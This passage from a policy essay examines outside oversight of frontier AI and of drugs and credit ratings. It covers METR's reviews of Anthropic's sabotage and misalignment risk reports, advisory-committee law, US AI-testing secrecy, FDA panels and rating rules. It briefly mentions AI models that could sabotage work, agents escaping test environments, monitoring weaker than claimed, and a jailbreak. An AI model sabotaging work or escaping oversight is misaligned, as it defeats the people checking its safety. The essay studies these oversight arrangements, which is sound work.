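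UK AISI also described practical problems that a promise of access does not solve. It considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company planned to release. This would give testers more time, but nobody had worked out how similar the proxy needed to be, which was also a problem with ARC's GPT-4 tests. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that records them can train its next model to answer them well. The institute therefore suggested guarantees that companies would not log its tests.

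Access is still largely voluntary, as Apollo Research said in May 2026. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the trade body of the leading developers, says that companies "may engage" outside assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. That is reasonable advice for a company, but it lets the company decide what would be useful. Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to check developers' safety claims.

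### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, more access to its records than most developers have given theirs, and the usefulness of that access depended heavily on its exact terms. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked the company's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts, so it could tell what had been withheld from readers.

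Having access did not always lead the expert to agree with the company. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating AI research was low (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one.

The next review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the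 public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

That last finding is a good argument for private access, since nobody could have reached it from the public report. But Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The unflattering result is some reassurance. Still, an evaluator who knows that the company can stop publication may write more cautiously, and a list of redactions would not show this.

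Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier, too late to apply to that review. Six METR researchers would get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, and employees would be encouraged to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR published. Anthropic could still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its model designs, and METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

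On November 5 METR published its first findings from this deeper kind of access, in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But for this study Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories in the October announcement.

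In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR also said that much of the evidence redacted from its study was open to more than one interpretation. Another expert might therefore disagree with METR about that evidence, but no other expert outside the company can see it.

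Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the desks and laptops but not the power, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there and the bank cannot send them home. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has at any time, and that METR has too few people for the job. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad 2026), written for the legal website Just Security, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

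Gyges's conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes a little too far. METR has published awkward findings about Anthropic, and a company that dropped its evaluators after a bad report would be pressed to explain why. But that pressure depends on people noticing and caring, and it would be weakest when a company had the most to hide.

### Secrecy agreements and the fear of losing access

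An evaluator normally has to sign an agreement before seeing confidential material. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication because the company had shared sensitive information. Some control of this kind is hard to avoid, but an agreement that protects a training method can also delay or soften bad news about safety.

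Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. He counts METR's reviews of Anthropic as an example. The reader has to trust the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty. In another project, which drew on information from several developers, METR did not say which developer some facts came from and deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. This approach is close to the airline program's. It probably persuaded developers to reveal more, but it would also hide an unusually careless company, as the airline program would hide a careless airline.

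Shlegeris also asks how to grade a developer that won't share its evidence. If the evaluator makes its best guess, a company with an unusually bad record does better by keeping quiet. If the evaluator assumes the worst, the company's staff may dismiss the grade as ill-informed. Some Google DeepMind employees reacted that way when a rating project marked Google down on security for disclosing little. The FDA avoids this dilemma because it can withhold approval.

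Evaluators who fear losing access can soften their reports even where no agreement forbids criticism, and this fear is stronger for some than for others. In reply to a comment about this, Shlegeris said that being shut out would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its existence, since most of its work does not depend on official relationships with developers. Losing access would do much more harm to an organization that mainly tests unreleased models.

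Employees can also lose their access. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute its account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

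Both accounts could be partly true. A company can want its staff to help an evaluator and still have legitimate rules about what they send and how. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the researchers broke those rules or whether dismissal was a fair response. Whoever was right, other employees now have a reason to check with a lawyer before talking to an evaluator. Evaluators learn which documents to ask for partly through those conversations. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

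A clear written rule would help both sides. It could specify which staff may talk to the evaluator, what they must hold back, and that nobody will be punished for answering questions within those limits. Federal research centers have something like this in their sponsoring agreements, and airline employees have a similar promise that reporting an honest mistake will not lead to a penalty.

### A national AI laboratory

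The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) sponsored by the Commerce Department. The lab would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, look for security weaknesses, and advise on standards and export controls. The federation suggests either a prototype with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or something closer to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense center with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

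The model suits AI because a center can handle classified material, in addition to its usual advantages in pay and continuity. Developers would also have less reason to fear showing a center their trade secrets, since it is banned from competing with them. METR offers some of the same reassurance, but it depends on companies inviting it in.

The proposal does not give the laboratory a right to examine unreleased models. It points out that the laboratory could save money by studying models others have already trained, and says that the laboratory should work closely with industry. FFRDC status would not provide that right either. The purchasing rule gives such centers access to the data of government suppliers. Several AI developers sell to the government, but an agency that buys access to a chatbot does not gain a right to test the next one. The laboratory would begin with about the same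 access as the department's existing center, which tests by agreement.

The laboratory could try to copy the airline program. Developers would give it records of accidents and near misses, such as agents escaping from a test environment. In return, they would get combined results and a promise that the government would not use the records to punish them. I can't be sure, but some developers might well join, because an accident at one company brings regulation and bad publicity for all of them. But the FAA can inspect an airline that looks suspicious, whereas no American agency can inspect an AI developer on safety grounds. There are also so few leading developers that removing their names from the data would not disguise them for long.

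Congress would probably have to require access before the laboratory could test individual models. A law could require developers above a certain size to give the laboratory their final model for a fixed period before release, and to let it fine-tune the model and see the relevant safety records. The law would also need penalties for anyone at the laboratory who leaked the material. Developers would object to the delay and the security risk. The security risk is serious, because a building holding several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies. The laboratory's staff could avoid some of that risk by working on the companies' own premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

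The sponsor is another weak point. An agency can set up an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to judge the FFRDC's work, and the Federation expected the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to supply that expertise. But the Center has struggled to keep a director, and even the small version of the laboratory would cost more than the Center does.

Setting up such a laboratory would also take time. The Federation estimates that recent ones took about 18 months from the first announcement. Under the 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules, an agency must publish at least one notice of its plans instead of three, but still has to do so 90 days ahead. The department could use the wait to negotiate access with developers and write the terms into the laboratory's founding agreement, including how soon a researcher who has seen one company's secrets may work for another.

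## What has to happen in public

An adviser with full access to the evidence can still misread it, or tell officials what they want to hear. Outsiders can notice this only if they know what officials asked, what evidence the adviser used and what the adviser concluded. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires US agencies to disclose most of this when they take advice from a committee. But the act has large gaps, and two of them applied to the AI bodies the US government planned in late 2023.

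### A drug panel's day

On June 10, 2024, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss donanemab, Eli Lilly's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Much of what FACA requires had to happen before the meeting began.

No committee may meet without a charter that states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The agency files the charter with Congress. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it, so an official can't quietly assemble a group of advisers and keep it going for a decade.

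The membership must also be fairly balanced in the views it represents and the work it has to do. DiAngelo (2024) explains in *What we heard at FDA's listening session on Advisory Committee processes* that agencies have a lot of freedom in deciding what that means. Only three of the 11 people who could vote on donanemab were standing members of the committee. The FDA had added the other eight for that meeting. Temporary members usually know more about the disease, but adding them also lets the agency pick most of the voters after it knows which product they will judge.

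The FDA then announces the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. At least two business days before the meeting, it posts the briefing papers from the company and from FDA staff. That leaves little time to find a flaw in hundreds of pages, but reporters, investors and rival researchers do read them.

A federal employee, the "designated federal officer", must approve the agenda and attend the meeting, and can end it. This prevents a committee from becoming a private lobby with official status. It also gives the agency a good deal of control over what the public hears the experts discuss.

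Anyone may watch, and members of the public may speak or send written comments. DiAngelo notes that an FDA committee doesn't have to discuss anything they say. Other committees allow much less than the FDA's hour for speakers. In 2023, a committee on nuclear exports limited speakers to two minutes each and 20 minutes in all, with a possible lottery if too many people signed up (Federal Register, 2023).

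After a meeting, the committee must have detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. The public can inspect the minutes and the papers that members received, except for material that freedom of information law protects. The FDA goes further and publishes transcripts. For example, all 11 voters supported donanemab, which the agency approved three weeks later, and a doctor who doubts that decision can read each adviser's reasons in the transcript.

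The transcripts sometimes show the advice at its worst. In December 2023 a panel on blood tests for cancer spent much of its time on whether the tests should have to reduce deaths. An FDA official kept reminding the panel that the agency had no legal authority to require this. The exchange was embarrassing, but the transcript let readers see which parts of the advice to ignore.

An agency can close all or part of a meeting, but it must give its reasons in writing. Acceptable grounds include classified information, trade secrets and personal privacy. A drug panel, for example, could close its meeting for an hour to hear how a company makes its product. Even a committee that meets entirely behind closed doors still needs a charter, a balanced membership and minutes.

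Committees often fall short of these rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* criticizes some for making important decisions outside their public meetings or failing to put documents online. It also reports that 960 committees cost about $373 million in 2019, or roughly $390,000 each. Officials who want quick advice have a reason to seek it another way.

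### Ways around the law

The FDA once paid a federation of scientific societies to study the safety of food and cosmetic ingredients, and the federation appointed its own panel of experts. A trade publication sued to attend the panel's meetings. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that FACA did not apply, because the federation had set up the panel and the FDA did not control it. An agency can therefore put the same question to the same scientists through a contractor, and nobody has to announce the meeting. Federally funded research centers give most of their advice this way.

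Subcommittees are another gap, because they can usually meet in private if they report to a full committee rather than to the agency. The full committee is supposed to debate a subcommittee's proposals before adopting them, but a short public debate over a finished draft won't reveal much about how the subcommittee arrived at it.

Congress has also exempted some bodies completely, including advisers to the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. A 2002 law lets the secretary of homeland security exempt that department's committees one at a time. The National Academy of Sciences has lighter rules. It must name its panelists and open the meetings where they gather evidence, but they can deliberate in private.

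FACA carries no fines. Someone who thinks an agency has broken it can go to court, but the committee may finish its work before the judge rules.

### The FDA's expert panels

In 2025 the FDA held expert panels on talc, infant formula, testosterone, menopause hormones and antidepressants in pregnancy, but it did not run them as advisory committees.

The public could watch these panels, so secrecy was not the main complaint. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* relayed criticism that Commissioner Marty Makary had picked the panelists personally, that the agency did not have to publish briefing papers, and that it gave the public less notice than usual. Hargreaves (2025) reports in *FDA Expert Panels Lack Balance in Pursuit of ‘Gold Standard Science’* that nine of the ten experts on the antidepressant panel presented information stressing the drugs' risks. Untreated depression in pregnancy is also dangerous,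 and a viewer could easily have concluded that the profession was nearly unanimous.

Adriane Fugh-Berman, a critic of drug industry influence who attended the menopause meeting, called it "a parody" in MedPage Today's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics*. She thought most of the panelists would not have qualified for an advisory committee. The consultant Steven Grossman credited the panel with quickly drawing attention to an important subject, but he thought the poor process made its conclusions highly suspect.

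Makary has defended the panels by calling formal committees slow, bureaucratic and expensive. The FDA's description of the panels, quoted in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, also contains a legal defense in the phrase "individual experts may offer their recommendations". The word "individual" matters because federal rules exempt a group whose members each give their own opinion, as long as the agency isn't seeking the advice of the group as a whole.

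Daval and Kesselheim, the two FDA scholars, argue that the panels resemble advisory committees closely enough that the agency may be breaking the law (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). They have a good case, because if an official chooses ten people and nine of them give much the same advice, the lack of a vote makes little practical difference. In November 2025, four months after the menopause panel, the FDA announced that it was removing the most prominent warnings from menopause hormones, as most of the panelists had wanted.

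The agency also began to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then its top drug regulator, told KFF Health News (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*) that such meetings were mainly useful for letting the public see how the FDA worked. The agency had started publishing its rejection letters, which Tidmarsh thought offered similar transparency. The letters are a real improvement, but they give only the agency's side, so a patient cannot tell whether independent experts would have agreed, and they arrive after the decision, when it is too late to object.

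### AI committees under the law

The US government has had AI advisers who met in public. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law that took effect in 2021, and the committee began work in 2022 with 27 members. They included people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, universities and civil society groups. The committee operated under FACA, so it webcast its meetings and took comments from the public. It covered broad subjects such as jobs, research and civil rights. It never had to judge a particular model, which would have raised harder questions about trade secrets and security.

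The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence met in private at first and opened its meetings only after a lawsuit. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the country should use AI for defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. Its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which sold technology to the government or hoped to.

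The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued in September 2019 for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. The government argued that freedom of information law did not apply because the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December. The government then argued that FACA did not apply because an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both an agency and an advisory committee.

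The commission then held public meetings and released records. EPIC's victory shows that dealing with national security does not by itself exempt a committee from FACA, since the commission could still close discussions of classified material. But the ruling came well over a year after the commission started work and seven months after it sent Congress an interim report. The final report followed in March 2021.

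### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security avoided any such lawsuit by exempting its AI board from the start. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in October 2023 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), published that April, explains the exemption in a single phrase, "the sensitive nature of the subject matter".

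The first 22 members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They served alongside civil rights leaders, academics, infrastructure executives and elected officials. The department kept FACA's idea of a balanced membership but dropped its requirement that meetings be open to the public.

All of the members except the secretary served as representatives of an outside interest, not as special government employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law that covers most FDA advisers did not apply to them. This was partly honest, since Altman was clearly not a neutral expert on how to regulate OpenAI. But the industry representative on an FDA panel speaks in public and has no vote. On this board, everyone except the secretary could vote, and the company chiefs gave their advice in private.

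FACA already allowed the department to close discussions that reasonably needed secrecy, such as how someone could use AI to shut down a particular power grid. The board's exemption from FACA also covered any conversation about what duties AI companies should have. In November 2024 the department published voluntary guidelines that it had developed with the board. Readers can see the guidelines, but not what the companies asked for or whether anyone argued for stricter rules.

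### The NIST consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) didn't need an exemption for its AI safety consortium. It invited members in the same issue of the Federal Register that carried the nuclear export committee's notice, and both groups belonged to the Commerce Department. The nuclear committee promised minutes within 90 days, but FACA imposed no such duty on the consortium because of the consortium's legal form.

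FACA covers groups that give advice, whereas the consortium's agreements are for joint research. That distinction is clear when two laboratories develop a sensor together, but less clear when a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits discusses how to measure AI. One of the consortium's current task groups is supposed to identify and rank the gaps in the science of AI evaluation, using ideas from many kinds of organization, and an advisory committee could be given the same assignment.

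Research agreements also come with confidentiality rules. The federal law that governs them requires NIST to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information it gets from a member, and allows it to withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years. A developer would be unwise to share unreleased work without such protection. Neither rule stops NIST from publishing an agenda, or a summary that leaves the secrets out.

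NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But in May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had published a news item about a December 2024 meeting, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, but an outsider could not learn from it whether OpenAI or Google had argued for an easier test.

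Members can't easily fill the gap themselves. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted in July 2026, the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one short approved paragraph. Members may share posts about NIST's AI work only if NIST wrote the original, and they must send NIST any planned opinion article for clearance. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go further.

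Part of this rule is sensible, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government seal of approval, and the approved paragraph states that NIST does not endorse products. But the rule also seems to cover a university researcher who thinks a task group's draft is too weak. The researcher would need permission from NIST, the agency they wanted to criticize, to say so publicly, while an adviser on an FDA panel can make that kind of objection in front of reporters.

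Britain has no general law like FACA. A code of practice encourages its scientific advisory committees to publish their minutes, but it is only guidance, and ministers presented the Frontier AI Taskforce as a startup inside government rather than a committee. The Taskforce's 2023 progress reports contained little about the advice its board had given.

### The halt to American evaluation reports

A government can also withhold its own experts' findings. The US center that tests AI models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used to release some of its evaluations. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026), the order set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

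A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's account. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the Commerce Department had already removed details of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May without explanation.

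The center still published an assessment with its British counterpart in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. Officials can evidently describe dangerous abilities in public when they want to. But Kimi K3 is foreign, and a government that published its rivals' failures while withholding those of its own companies would give the public a misleading picture. The published record is too thin to tell whether that is happening.

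Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Budd, a Republican, accepted that the National Security Agency should be involved but asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). Trump's own AI plan had directed the center to study these problems and publish its findings where appropriate.

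Five Democratic senators raised a broader problem in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter on August 3. On June 12 the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The two sides negotiated in private, and the department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days.

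The senators wanted to know what standards the government used, how a company could answer the evidence against it, and whether independent experts could help set the tests. They did not claim that the concern was false, but without published standards, outsiders could not tell whether the jailbreak justified shutting down two products worldwide, or whether officials would have treated another company's models the same way.

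The government finished a voluntary framework for testing models that month but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents anyway.

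In November the Associated Press reported another reason to worry about the center's independence, in a story published by ABC News. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political officials might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, which could easily happen alongside such interference.

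The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That council has traditionally operated under FACA, so the public may learn more about how the council reaches its conclusions than about the government's own tests.

### How much secrecy testing needs

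The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a thorough evaluation can be dangerous. NIST (2026) explains that developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see the worst a model could do. A full account of how such a model broke into a hospital's network would help attackers do the same. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers.

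The center also depends on developers' goodwill, because a developer could respond to an embarrassing report by refusing the next test. Some private testing is probably better than none, at least until Congress gives someone the power to require tests.

These are good reasons to withhold methods and details, but not everything. The center could name the model it tested, list the broad dangers it looked for, and state how much time and access it had. It could also report whether it found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it before release. This would reveal very little to an attacker but a lot to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, or to another expert who thought three days of testing was not enough.

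Standards need even less secrecy than findings. An examination board can publish a syllabus without giving away the questions, and the government could likewise explain what would make it restrict a model. Some developers might aim to stay just below a published threshold, which would be a problem if the threshold were badly chosen. But outside experts can point out a bad threshold only if it is published.

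Complete secrecy makes capture much harder to detect. If the center publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing wrong or found something that a company or a political official preferred to hide. Secrecy can hurt companies too. Given the administration's dispute with Anthropic, many people would suspect a political motive for restricting its models. If the concern was genuine, a published explanation could have shown that.

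The rules for closed advisory committee meetings offer a reasonable compromise. Officials could write down why they were withholding an evaluation, keep a full account of it, and give that account to the congressional committees that handle classified material. They could also set a date for reconsidering publication, because many findings become less sensitive once the developer has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. Some details about open-weight models such as Kimi K3 may need to stay secret for much longer, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it.

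## What force the expert's opinion carries

Publishing an expert's opinion does not oblige anyone to act on it. The FDA may legally approve a drug that all of its advisers opposed. For decades, though, a US bank could not buy a bond that private rating agencies had graded too low, whatever its supervisors thought of the borrower. There are also intermediate arrangements:

| What the opinion does | Example |
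|---|---|
| The agency may ignore it | A vote by an FDA advisory committee |
| The agency must answer it | A National Transportation Safety Board recommendation, to which the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days |
| It lets a regulator use certain powers | An alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI |
| It changes what a firm may do | A credit rating under the financial rules before the 2010 reform |

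A company should be willing to do more to get a favorable opinion when that opinion has legal effects. This is the usual reason for expecting capture to grow with legal force. But advice can have a lot of influence without any legal force, as the FDA's record shows.

### How often the FDA follows its panels

The FDA acted against its advisory committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, as Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019). They examined 376 meetings that ended in a vote. In three quarters of the disagreements the agency was stricter than its advisers, for example by holding back a drug they had supported. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, but had no clear link to members' conflicts of interest.

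*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions eventually matched 88% of the votes. But when the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it over the committee's opposition, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

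The difference is mostly a matter of timing:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The later totals are smaller because they leave out votes that a second meeting replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed, so it was stricter than the committees in 73% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same share. Over the following years, the agency approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs that committees had opposed.

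A late approval does not necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers, since the company may have produced better evidence in the meantime. But the agency took only eight drugs back to a committee for a second vote. For two other drugs, the cancer treatments selinexor and olaparib, advisers voted to wait for the results of a trial, and the FDA approved the drug before the results came in.

The 88% figure also makes the committees look more influential than they may be. Most votes on new drugs were favorable, so an agency that approved every drug without reading the votes would have matched 71% of them. The gap between 97% and 33% is more informative, but it doesn't show that the votes changed the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may be predicting what the FDA would do anyway, or that the FDA may organize a meeting to favor the decision it wants.

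That last possibility is worth checking because the agency is free to add temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compared the votes of temporary and permanent members at 88 meetings. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's later action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7%, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

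The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee at all, so it can have a good record of following advice while seeking it less often. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's most criticized break with its advisers in recent years concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an independent analysis predicted that they would fail. It then reanalyzed the data and told the FDA that one trial seemed to show a benefit.

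The FDA and Biogen, the maker of Aduhelm, set up a joint working group. House investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in a year (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022). Nobody knows the true total because the FDA did not keep a clear record of informal contacts.

The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint document for the advisory committee, which usually receives a separate account of the evidence from each side. FDA staff asked Biogen to move one paragraph, which the agency had drafted, into the company's own section. The agency's statisticians had serious doubts about the data, and the investigators concluded that the document did not adequately represent the disagreement.

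On November 6, 2020, none of the committee's 11 voting members supported approval. WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval* reports that ten voted against it and one was uncertain.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted badly to the idea of ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The FDA approved it on that basis on June 7, without consulting the committee again.

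Three members resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings. BNN Bloomberg's *Harvard Expert Quits FDA Panel as Biogen Drug Furor Grows* quotes his complaint that the question of approving a drug for lowering amyloid alone "was specifically excluded from discussion". Another, the neurologist David Knopman, had recused himself from the November vote because he had already criticized the trial results in public.

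The FDA argued that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Its own review found no evidence that the early contacts with Biogen were inappropriate, though it said that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects and that the joint document was a mistake. It is reasonable for the agency to help a company develop a drug for a disease with so few treatments. It is harder to defend changing the grounds for approval after none of the experts had supported the drug, and then not asking them about the new grounds.

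The committee's view prevailed in the market, though not at the agency. Several major hospitals refused to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had hoped for up to $18 billion a year in sales but took in $3 million in 2021, and it abandoned the drug in 2024. The hospitals and Medicare could see the evidence for themselves, so the committee's vote may not have been what persuaded them, but anyone who wanted to turn the drug down could cite it.

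### How ratings became permission

Credit ratings gained legal force in a different way. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred banks from buying "speculative" securities and relied on the rating agencies' manuals to identify them. In practice, banks could buy only securities rated about BBB or better. Regulators of insurers and pension funds later took similar steps, according to a Mercatus Center history of the agencies. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009 that such rules had given private judgments the force of law.

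The 1975 rule on brokers' capital extended the idea and created the NRSRO category of officially recognized rating agencies. SEC staff privately doubted that the ratings were reliable and argued for using market prices instead. The SEC used the ratings anyway and recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

The rule made brokers count their bonds at less than market value when they calculated their capital, in case they had to sell in a hurry. Until 2014, a firm that owned a company's seven-year bonds, rated by two recognized agencies, deducted 7% of their market value if both agencies graded them as investment grade, and 15% if not.

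With two good grades, the deduction was $700,000. If one agency then lowered its grade by one step, from BBB− to BB+, the deduction rose to $1.5 million. The firm had to find another $800,000 of capital or sell the bonds, even if its own analysts thought the agency was wrong.

The better grade was therefore worth money apart from any information it contained. If capital cost the firm five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra $800,000 would cost it $40,000 a year, or 0.4% of the value of the bonds. The firm would accept up to 0.4 percentage points less interest on bonds with the better grade. If enough buyers were in the same position, a company selling $500 million of bonds could save up to $2 million a year by getting the better grade, about nine times S&P's maximum fee for such a deal.

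Once rules require a rating, an agency sells permission for investors to hold the bond as well as an opinion about its risk. The law professor Frank Partnoy called this permission a "regulatory license" in 1999. Investors may stop paying attention to an agency's opinions if they are poor, but they still need the permission. New competitors could not easily take the business away because they first needed the SEC's recognition. White noted that there were only three recognized agencies at the end of 2000.

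The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested part of this argument using the SEC's 2003 recognition of DBRS, a smaller agency that was already rating many companies. Recognition made those ratings count under the rules but did not make them more accurate. Afterward, companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction of their DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one step better than the other agencies' lowered borrowing costs by about 0.39 percentage points, and the effect was larger near the boundary of investment grade.

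Partnoy's argument explains less about the agencies' behavior. Permission was probably a large part of what they sold, but not all of it. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes them as charging issuers for the license, but Moody's and S&P had both started charging issuers before the 1975 rule. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became less accurate as Fitch grew, which also suggests that the agencies had cared about their reputations before then.

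### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators now expect a bank to determine for itself that a borrower can repay. Since 2014 a broker has been able to use the smaller deductions if it decides, under its own written policies, that a bond carries minimal credit risk.

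This removed the sudden jump in the example above, because a downgrade no longer raises the broker's deduction automatically. An SEC examiner can ask why the firm still thinks the bond is safe. But the firm that benefits from a low deduction now makes the judgment, so the reform replaced one conflict of interest with another. Brokers and banks can still consult ratings, and small ones are likely to do so because they cannot analyze every bond themselves. Many investment funds and bond indexes also use ratings under their own rules, which Congress did not change.

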